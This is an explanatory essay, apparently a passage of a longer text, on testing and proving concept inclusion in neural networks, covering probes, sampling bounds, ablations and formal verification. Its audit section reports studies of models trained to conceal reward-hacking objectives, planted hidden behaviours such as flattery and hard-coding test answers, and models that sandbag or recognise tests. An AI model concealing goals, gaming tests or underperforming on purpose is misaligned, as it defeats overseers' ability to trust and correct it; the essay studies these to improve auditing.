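The cut-off for "animal" needs the most care, because lowering it makes inclusion easier to satisfy. If it is low enough, "animal" applies to every picture, so "teapot" includes "animal" just as "dog" does. To avoid this, the examiner can set each cut-off where the internal score best matches the model's answers to "Is this an animal?" or "Is this a dog?" on a separate group of pictures. The examiner should also report how often "animal" applies to teapots.

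The domain determines what counts as a counterexample. A claim about photographs of real things is much weaker than a claim about every possible grid of pixels, and neither covers written descriptions. The model's answers and its internal scores may disagree, so the examiner should test both and report the results separately.

### Pictures and labels

The examiner should use photographs they take after the model's training has ended, rather than relying on pictures from the developer. The model may have seen the developer's pictures in training. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the test can correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

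Labels can also determine the result in advance. If the examples of animals include dogs, a probe for "animal" will learn to respond to dogs because the examiner labelled them as animals. The examiner should therefore train this probe on cats, horses, fish and beetles, with plants, tools and furniture as the contrast, and leave out dogs. If the probe then responds to dogs, the model must represent dogs and other animals alike in some respect.

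The contrasting examples for the "dog" probe should include many other animals. A probe that learns to tell dogs from teapots may only be detecting animals, which would make inclusion trivial.

Even with these precautions, the "animal" probe may have learned to detect fur and eyes, so that it responds to teddy bears as well as dogs. Adding teddy bears to the contrasting examples helps with that mistake. The examiner can guard against unforeseen mistakes by locating each concept with a second method that has different weaknesses. LEACE needs labels, for example, while a sparse autoencoder doesn't. If the labelled method finds "animal" in pictures of poodles but the autoencoder's "animal" feature doesn't activate, feature absorption is a likely explanation, and the examiner shouldn't count the poodles as counterexamples. If both methods miss "animal" in the same pictures, and the model also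 answers no when asked whether they show animals, the evidence against inclusion is strong.

### Counting exceptions

The examiner next runs the model on new pictures and measures the activation coverage of "animal" over "dog". If "dog" applies to 1,000 pictures and "animal" applies to 990 of those, the coverage is 0.99. The examiner should compare this with the base rate, the share of all the pictures to which "animal" applies.

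The examiner can check the procedure by shuffling the labels among the training pictures, retraining the probes, and repeating the measurement. Coverage should fall to about the base rate. If it stays high, something in the procedure is producing it.

The ten exceptions are harder to interpret, because inclusion allows none but every probe has some error. The examiner can estimate that error by testing the "animal" probe on other animals. If it also misses 1% of cats and horses, measurement error would explain ten misses among 1,000 dogs. If it misses only 0.1%, error would explain about one of the ten, and the examiner should look closely at the others.

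The model's own answers don't depend on a probe, so here the examiner can hope for no exceptions at all. Suppose the model calls $n$ things dogs and agrees every time that they are animals. If the true rate of violations is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

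because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 300 cases without a violation give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 cases bring the bound down to 0.1%.

Only pictures that the model calls dogs count towards $n$. If dogs appear in 2% of the photographs, the examiner needs 150,000 photographs to get 3,000 cases. The cases must also be independent, because a thousand frames from a video of one spaniel contain little more information than a single frame.

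The bound holds only for the distribution the examiner drew the pictures from. A test on photographs from British parks, for example, supports no conclusion about drawings or robots. According to Casper and colleagues, a finite number of queries can never guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. He finds it very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test.

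### Looking for a dog that is not an animal

Random photographs will rarely include the cases most likely to refute the claim, so the examiner has to look for them. Carnap's linguist asked about unicorns for the same reason. An examiner might start with an ordinary terrier and change one property at a time, giving it steel bones, then a battery instead of a stomach, then a body with no living cells. The examiner could also test Putnam's robots from Mars, ghosts of dogs, cartoon dogs and a dog carved from butter.

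The examiner should ask the model the two questions in separate conversations. A model that has just said that something is a dog can infer from the sentence "dogs are animals" that the thing is an animal, so its answers can agree even if it would have denied this when asked only the second question. The right answer to some questions should be "no", in case the model tends to say "yes". The examiner should also ask each question several times, because a single odd reply isn't enough evidence.

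Less direct questions are useful too. The examiner can show the model a picture of a robot terrier beside two cats, ask what is in it, and ask in another conversation how many animals there are. If the model answers "a dog and two cats" to the first question and "two" to the second, the examiner may have found a counterexample.

People also call a toy a dog and deny that it is an animal, while still believing that dogs are animals, because they are using "dog" loosely. Asking about a "real dog" would exclude the toy, but for many people "real dog" already implies "animal", so the question may produce the agreement it was supposed to test. It is better to decide in advance whether toys and robots belong to the domain, and to report the results with and without them.

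With access to the weights, the examiner can also search by calculation. If $s_{\text{dog}}$ and $s_{\text{animal}}$ are the two scores, one looks for a picture $x$ that makes

$$s_{\text{dog}}(x) - s_{\text{animal}}(x)$$

as large as possible. The weights determine the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on this difference. The examiner changes every pixel slightly in the helpful direction and repeats. Casper and colleagues report that such searches find failures in image systems much more effectively than unguided ones. Text is harder to search because there is no such thing as a slightly different word.

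The result may look like an ordinary cat with faint noise. It would still refute a claim about every grid of pixels, though not a claim about photographs. Casper and colleagues also describe searches that change the activations directly, which can be quicker. An activation with "dog" and without "animal" refutes inclusion only if some input produces it, but the examiner can use it as a target when searching for such an input.

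A search that finds no counterexamples doesn't support a bound of $3/n$, because the examiner chose the cases rather than drawing them at random. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a counterexample if one existed.

### Suppressing one concept at a time

If whatever is a dog is also an animal, then whatever isn't an animal isn't a dog, but something that isn't a dog may still be an animal. This suggests an experiment. The examiner shows the model pictures of dogs, suppresses "animal" in the activations, and checks whether the model stops applying "dog". Then the examiner suppresses "dog" and checks whether the model still applies "animal". When $u$ is a concept direction of length 1, one way to suppress it is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

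$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

On the reasoning above, suppressing "animal" should remove "dog" as well, while suppressing "dog" should leave "animal" in place. The results could also come out in other ways:

| After suppressing "animal" | After suppressing "dog" | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" disappears | "Animal" remains | The model relies on "animal" when it applies "dog" |
| "Dog" remains | "Animal" disappears | The model infers "animal" from "dog" |
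| "Dog" disappears | "Animal" disappears | The concepts share components, or the suppression damaged the model generally |
| "Dog" remains | "Animal" remains | Neither relies on the other, or the suppression missed a second copy |

Inclusion is compatible with all four. Suppose a network applies "animal" whenever it applies "dog", "cat", "horse" or another name on a long list. Then "dog" includes "animal" for every input, but suppressing "dog" on a picture of a dog removes "animal", and suppressing "animal" leaves "dog" untouched, which is the reverse of the expected result. The asymmetry is evidence of how the network gets from one concept to the other. It supports inclusion most when the examiner has already found no picture that gets "dog" without "animal" and wants to know whether that is a coincidence of the pictures sampled.

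Overlapping directions can hide the asymmetry even in a network that has it. Suppose the direction for "animal" is $(1, 0)$ with a cut-off of 1, and the direction for "dog" is $(0.6, 0.8)$ with a cut-off of 2. A dog produces the activation $(2, 2)$, which scores 2 for "animal" and 2.8 for "dog". Removing the "animal" direction leaves $(0, 2)$, and the "dog" score drops to 1.6, below its cut-off. Removing the "dog" direction leaves $(0.32, -0.24)$, and the "animal" score drops to 0.32, also below its cut-off. Removing either direction therefore eliminates both concepts.

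The examiner could instead remove only the part of the "dog" direction at right angles to "animal". This leaves $(2, 0)$, which scores 2 for "animal" and 1.2 for "dog", so "animal" remains and "dog" disappears. But this version assigns the overlap between the two directions to "animal". If the examiner assigns it to "dog" and removes only the part of the "animal" direction at right angles to "dog", the scores are 1.68 for "animal" and 2.8 for "dog", and neither concept disappears. The asymmetry may therefore depend on how the examiner assigns the overlap, so an honest report would include every version.

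The examiner can move the activation in random directions to check whether "dog" disappears merely because the intervention damaged the model. These changes must be as large as the one made by removing the "animal" direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically carries about 1/64 of an activation's length, so removing one changes almost nothing. If the "animal" direction carries a quarter of the length, the examiner should move the activation by a quarter of its length in random directions. The model should also still recognise teapots and answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether a picture was taken outdoors, because a model that has started to answer "no" to everything will also answer "no" to "dog".

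The examiner should repeat these tests in other layers. If the examiner suppresses "animal" in one layer, a later layer may recompute it from legs and fur, so the examiner may need to suppress it in every layer from some point onwards. Suppressing it in a late layer may have no effect because the model has already computed "dog". With 40 layers and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about two layers will show an effect by chance. The examiner should therefore either base the main result on the layer chosen in advance or require a false-alarm rate of 0.05/40, about 0.1%, in each layer.

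### Would the test catch a false claim?

The best test is a blind audit, in which auditors examine a model without being told what property its makers deliberately gave it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, using a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in the way its training was scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but the audit covered only one model and involved only four teams.

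Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of the same kind. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each of them one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as praising everything that Anthropic's researchers submit while treating other people normally. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

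The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best tool. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 on one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. Steering the models towards honesty made the results worse, because they reported faults they didn't have. On the most resistant models, no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

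These results support using a second model to generate counterexamples. They are weaker evidence against internal methods, because Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had to discover what was wrong, whereas an examiner of inclusion starts with a specific hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of it. In one case, an autoencoder's features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent never worked out that the model was hard-coding the answers to test cases. The evidence is also weaker because the auditing agent used a small, older model.

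Researchers could test the inclusion procedure in the same way. They would train 20 models, ten of them with a planted exception, such as calling greyhounds dogs but denying that they are animals, and ask the examiner which models have it. An examiner who guessed on each model would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. Success would show that the procedure can detect exceptions of this sort. But behaviours that researchers plant by brief retraining may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge about their own models.

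### Answers, activations and weights

Casper and colleagues call access "black-box" if the examiner can only submit inputs and see outputs, "grey-box" if the examiner also sees some internal information, such as activations, and "white-box" if the examiner has the weights and can retrain the model. They add "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and training data. The parts of the test need different amounts:

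| Part of the test | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|
| Asking about photographs and unreal cases | Answers |
| Training probes, measuring coverage | Activations |
| Suppressing a concept | Activations, and a way to change them as the model runs |
| Searching with gradients | Weights, or someone who will run the search on them |
| Checking whether the model trained on the test pictures | Training records |

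*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system. One clear counterexample found this way is enough to refute inclusion. Confirming inclusion is harder, because the examiner has to show that no counterexample exists. Casper and colleagues point out that queries can reveal failures, while understanding the internal computation can give evidence that there are none. They also accept that nobody can yet analyse a large model that thoroughly.

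An examiner can run white-box tests without being given the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the examiner sends in programs that run on the developer's computers. Under one arrangement, the examiner first develops the tests on a mock version of the model. De facto access would be enough for the suppression experiment, though the examiner would have to trust that the programs ran on the real model.

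*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), sets out four levels of assurance for auditing whole companies. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks, relies mostly on black-box access, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, though Brundage and colleagues call that estimate very uncertain. Auditors get white-box access only at the third level, which involves an engagement lasting years and which Brundage and colleagues consider very difficult at present. But a test of "dog" and "animal" needs deep access to one model and no access to the company's meetings or release decisions, so a developer could permit it long before agreeing to a third-level audit.

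### Access in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which was already its business partner, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly.

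On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including saved versions of models, source code and training data. Goodfire's work is closest to what the suppression experiment needs, because its researchers will analyse the insides of models during training, but this work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

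The terms are narrower than the September promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees its assessors may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. In the same piece, OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

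Publication has been another point of dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

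These programmes test for deception and sabotage, not for what a model counts as a dog. Their terms matter here because an examiner of inclusion would need much the same access, and because readers can't judge a finding of no problems unless the examiner is allowed to say which layers, data or versions were off limits.

### What the examiner takes on trust

An examiner who tests one model learns little about the answers users receive if their requests go to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that answers a fraction $\rho$ of requests with a cheaper substitute. If $\rho$ is 5% and the substitute always denies that dogs are animals, users will see a violation in about 5% of cases, even if the examiner has tested 3,000 dogs on the advertised model and found no violations.

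This is hard to detect from the outside. *API-TAIL* uses only the text that the service returns, but the auditor also needs the advertised model's weights for comparison, which rules out most of the leading companies' models. Honest providers also differ in how much randomness they allow and which standing instructions they add to a conversation. Those instructions could change the model's criteria without any substitution, for example by telling it to treat a toy company's robot dogs as pets.

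*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that reliably verifies which model a determined provider is running. The strongest method compares the exact probabilities the model assigns to its words, but not every service reveals them. Hardware that certifies which program and weights are running gives a better guarantee, but the provider has to install it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with deeper access record a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the deployed one. Auditors would need to repeat the comparison, since a model can change without a new name. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

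The examiner also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, which is too strong if the model can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists a model's ability to recognise tests among the limits of testing a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

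A question about a terrier with steel bones looks like a philosophy exercise, so a model may give the textbook answer that all dogs are animals while treating robot dogs differently in ordinary work. This can happen even if the model has no obvious reason to mislead the examiner. The examiner can put the same cases into everyday requests, such as sorting a family's photographs or counting the animals on a farm, and compare the results with the direct answers. If they disagree, the everyday results are the better guide to how the model will apply the words for its users.

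## Can inclusion be proved for every input?

An examiner who finds no exception among 3,000 dogs can put a limit on how often exceptions occur. A proof would show that there are none. If $s_{\text{dog}}$ and $s_{\text{animal}}$ are a network's two scores, and $t_{\text{dog}}$ and $t_{\text{animal}}$ are the cut-offs, the proof has to show that no input $x$ in the domain satisfies

$$s_{\text{dog}}(x) > t_{\text{dog}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{animal}}(x) \leq t_{\text{animal}}$$

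*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the general problem. A program called a verifier takes a network, a condition on the input and an unwanted condition on the output. It must decide whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second.

Inclusion can be proved for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose outputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are never negative, as in the common design that outputs zero until a threshold. "Dog" applies when $h_1 > 1$, and "animal" applies when $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. If $h_1$ is above 1, adding $h_2$ can't bring the total down to 1, so "dog" includes "animal" for every input. This proof depends on the design ruling out negative outputs. If the neurons could output any number, inclusion would fail because the two concepts have different directions.

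### Checking every case

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. For the network that adds modulo 113, this takes 12,769 runs and requires no understanding of how the network works.

An examiner can check every input to a language model if the domain is narrow enough. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the examiner could put each one into "Is a ___ a dog?" and "Is a ___ an animal?" and record the more probable answer. The answers to these 100,000 questions would settle whether inclusion holds for that wording and those tokens. Filling the gap with two tokens would take 5 billion questions. Even texts of only 20 tokens are too many to check, since there are about $10^{94}$ of them.

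The same problem arises with pictures. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Any feasible proof therefore has to cover many inputs in one step, which requires the examiner to know something about how the network treats them.

### Proof from a reverse-engineered mechanism

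In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used knowledge of a network's mechanism to shorten proofs about it. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to run them all for comparison. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences.

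The researchers worked out the mechanism of one network and confirmed that the others were similar. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 5, 12, 30, 31, the number 31 gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets nearly all the rest. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such small numbers.

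Gross and colleagues then devised 102 proof strategies that each give a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A strategy consists of a program and a general argument that, for any network of this design, the program's result can't exceed the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network's weights completes the proof for that network. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

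One strategy checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, it is enough to check simpler sequences that contain 50, end in 30, and have only one other number, either 10 or 20. The simpler sequences keep the last number because the network makes its prediction from that position. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 10s and 20s can't harm the prediction more than the worse of the two would alone.

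Shorter strategies use more of the mechanism. The table shows the average bounds for the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the calculation separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the bounds | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

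The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first and loses little accuracy. The last two proofs show how accuracy is lost when a proof treats connected quantities separately. For example, if $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 10 in one case, and $f$ is 10 and $g$ is 0 in the other, their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives only 0. The researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy by moving the part that varies with the shared quantity from one function to the other before taking minimums.

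Bounds were also tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. A loose bound may therefore mean that the examiner's account of the mechanism is inaccurate, or just that the proof is crude.

The same method could be applied to inclusion, because it works with any score for the network's behaviour. An examiner would score each input 1 if inclusion holds for it and 0 if not. But inclusion allows no exceptions, so the proved average would have to be 1. A lower bound of 95.3% would still allow violations on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences.

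### Larger networks

These proofs get harder as networks get deeper, because small errors accumulate. To compute attention, a network multiplies several matrices, or tables of numbers. Gross and colleagues could approximate each matrix closely with a simpler one, but they didn't know how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. Their bound on the total error was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless.

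Later work extended the approach to other small networks. Researchers had previously described the behaviour of one part of modular-addition networks by running through its inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for that part. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a good explanation should give a tight bound with little computation.

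Until recently, researchers had to write such a proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct one from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for several layers. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on the error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + r_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $r_l$ bounds the new error at that layer. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is about 102, even if the real errors mostly cancel out.

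The paper tested the idea on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. Its proof treats each neuron as if only the strongest feature mattered, and counts the effect of the other features as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total on average. A penalty during training raised this to 80%, but the crosscoder then rebuilt activations about 20% less accurately. The bounds were informative within a single layer but not for the whole model, and the paper describes the procedure as not yet practical for large models.

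Another way to make the proof easier is to cover only inputs near a chosen one. Hadad and colleagues did this for circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly produce some behaviour. They placed a copy of the circuit beside the whole network, gave both the same input, and used a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The bound holds for every picture within a small distance of the original, including those nobody has tested. Circuits that researchers had selected by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the picture.

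An examiner could place detectors for "dog" and "animal" side by side in the same way. But verifiers often use approximate bounds to save time, so a verifier may neither prove inclusion nor find a counterexample, and this isn't evidence against inclusion.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) covers the largest language models in this line of work. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far sparse autoencoders, and similar networks that imitate one stage of a layer, depart from the models they are meant to describe. They worked mostly on GPT-2 but also covered several newer models, including Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters.

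For a given sentence, the proof is meant to cover every version in which synonyms replace some of the words. These versions are too numerous to list, so Ladner and Althoff enclosed them in a continuous region. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved limit on the autoencoder's error in any single entry of the activation was typically below 1. Rewording a sentence can change the activation itself by about that much. The limits were higher in later layers. Searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the higher limits weren't due only to a weakness of the verifier.

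Retraining the autoencoder for one layer reduced the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably remained among the strongest when the wording changed. An examiner will therefore rarely be able to prove that an "animal" feature stays prominent in every rewording of a sentence about a dog. Part of the instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

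These proofs also begin partway through the model. Verifiers can't yet follow a whole region of inputs through all the layers of such a model, so Ladner and Althoff ran sample sentences and drew a region around the resulting activations at each layer. The limit holds for everything in that region, but they haven't proved that every rewording produces an activation inside it. They propose to verify each layer separately and show that its possible outputs fit inside the next layer's region. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small for this.

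### Specifications written in concepts

To prove anything about wheels or ears, an examiner first has to connect those words to the network's numbers. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) makes this connection with a second network, CLIP. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and gives a picture a list similar to those of captions that fit it.

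The network they examined, ResNet18, sorts pictures into ten classes, including trucks, cars and dogs. One of their specifications was

$$\text{predict(truck)} \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

It requires that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in its activation than "ears".

To find a direction for a concept such as "metallic", the researchers averaged CLIP's lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They also trained a translation from ResNet18's activations to CLIP's. If $z$ is an activation of ResNet18, its translation is $Mz + d$, where the matrix $M$ and the list $d$ come from training. The condition "wheels > ears" then means

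$$\cos(Mz+d,\; q_{\text{wheels}}) > \cos(Mz+d,\; q_{\text{ears}})$$

where $q_{\text{wheels}}$ and $q_{\text{ears}}$ are the caption directions. The length of $Mz + d$ appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves a comparison of two weighted sums. ResNet18's final step is also just a set of weighted sums. A standard solver can therefore search for an activation that gives "truck" but has "ears" at least as strong as "wheels". If none exists, the specification holds, and each search took at most a few seconds.

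Mangal and colleagues found that requiring a specification to hold for every possible input was too strict, because most inputs are meaningless patterns of pixels. They therefore limited the search to a box of activations. To define the box, they recorded the activations of many pictures that ResNet18 classified as trucks, and took the smallest and largest value of each of the 512 entries. A proof for the whole box covers any picture whose activation lies inside it.

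In two dimensions, suppose every point with $z_1$ from 1 to 2 and $z_2$ from 0 to 1 gets the label "truck", and "wheels" exceeds "ears" by $2z_1 - z_2$. This difference is smallest at the corner $(1, 1)$, where it equals 1, so the specification holds throughout the box. If the box extends down to $z_1 = 0$, the difference falls to −1 at $(0, 1)$. The solver will report this point as a counterexample even if no photograph produces it. A box with 512 dimensions has about $10^{154}$ corners, and most of them are probably far from any real picture's activation.

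Violations became smaller when the researchers used only correctly classified pictures to define the box, and smaller still when they divided the trucks among 11 smaller boxes. But they concluded that the properties hold only in small regions. All the specifications held in a few boxes, but each of those contained only a single activation, so testing that activation would have given the same information.

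Even a proof for a large box would depend on the translation into CLIP's space. The researchers tested the translation on pictures they had held back, and trucks usually scored higher for relevant concepts than for irrelevant ones. But the translation can go wrong. ResNet18 classified one picture of an aeroplane as "ship", while CLIP correctly classified it as "plane". ResNet18's activation still gave "ship" after being translated into CLIP's space, so it didn't match the activation CLIP itself produced from the picture.

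To test inclusion, an examiner could write "predict(dog) ⇒ animal > vehicle" in the same language. This condition would be easier to satisfy than inclusion, because it only compares two concepts. A picture of a teapot might score slightly higher for "animal" than for "vehicle" without counting as an animal. A proof of inclusion would need a cut-off for "animal" as well as a direction.

### Models that decide by rules

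A model's makers can avoid much of this translation by building the model to use named concepts from the start. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, called H-CMR. A neural network detects some basic concepts in the input, and the model derives the others with learned rules, such as "$C_3$ is true if $C_0$ is true and $C_1$ is false". Each derived concept can have several rules, and another neural network sets how much weight each rule gets for a particular input.

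The rules are few enough to write out in logic, so a standard program for checking logical formulas can test a constraint against all of them. Debot and colleagues give the example of a constraint that "white wings" and "pigeon" must both be false whenever "black wings" is true. The formula includes extra symbols for the choice of rule, so the program can cover every possible choice.

Suppose such a model has two rules for "dog":

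$$\text{dog} \leftarrow \text{animal} \land \text{snout}, \qquad \text{dog} \leftarrow \text{animal} \land \neg\text{feathers}$$

Both rules require "animal". If "animal" is false, each rule gives 0, and so does any weighted mixture of them. "Dog" therefore includes "animal" for every picture, whichever rule the model prefers. Now suppose there is a third rule:

$$\text{dog} \leftarrow \text{leash} \land \text{snout}$$

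The checker will find a possible violation in which "leash" and "snout" are true and "animal" is false. The model may never use this rule without an animal present, but the rules alone don't guarantee that.

Working with concepts also reduces the number of cases. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, however many pixels the picture has. One dataset that Debot and colleagues use has 112 concepts describing birds, which gives about $5 \times 10^{33}$ combinations, so a checker would have to reason about the formulas instead of listing the cases. In their experiments, they measured accuracy and the effect of correcting mistaken concepts but didn't run the checker on a trained model, so the constraint on wings is only an example of what one could verify.

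H-CMR also lets people write rules or restrict the ones it learns, so its makers could guarantee inclusion by requiring "animal" in every rule for "dog". But the proof wouldn't cover the neural network's detection of the basic concepts. If the network detects "animal" and "snout" in a picture of a teddy bear, the first rule gives "dog", and the proof remains valid. A proof about H-CMR's rules also doesn't apply to an ordinary image classifier or language model, which has no such list of rules to check.

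### A proved statement and its label

In the example with two neurons, the proof shows that $h_1 > 1$ guarantees $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. The proof would be the same if the label "dog" were replaced with "teapot", so it doesn't establish whether $h_1$ has anything to do with dogs. To check that, the examiner still needs the tests on pictures and interventions that the proof was supposed to go beyond.

Barbiero and colleagues prove a similar requirement. An examiner can check a network's decisions through a small set of concepts only if the concepts keep all the information relevant to the task and their translation into a person's terms is sound. A translation is sound if the original and translated terms apply to the same objects. For example, "red" can be translated into Latin as "rubrum" but not as "unum", which means "one". To confirm that a network's "red" matches a person's, an examiner still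 has to compare the objects each applies to, and usually only a sample is available.

The gap is smaller when the claim concerns a network's own outputs. Suppose an image classifier has separate outputs for "dog" and "animal", with fixed cut-offs. A proof that it labels every possible grid of pixels "animal" whenever it labels it "dog" would establish that its criterion for "dog" includes its criterion for "animal". The examiner wouldn't have to show that either criterion matches what people mean. If the proof concerns a direction that a probe found inside a language model, the examiner also has to show that the direction represents the concept and that its cut-off matches the point at which the model applies the word.
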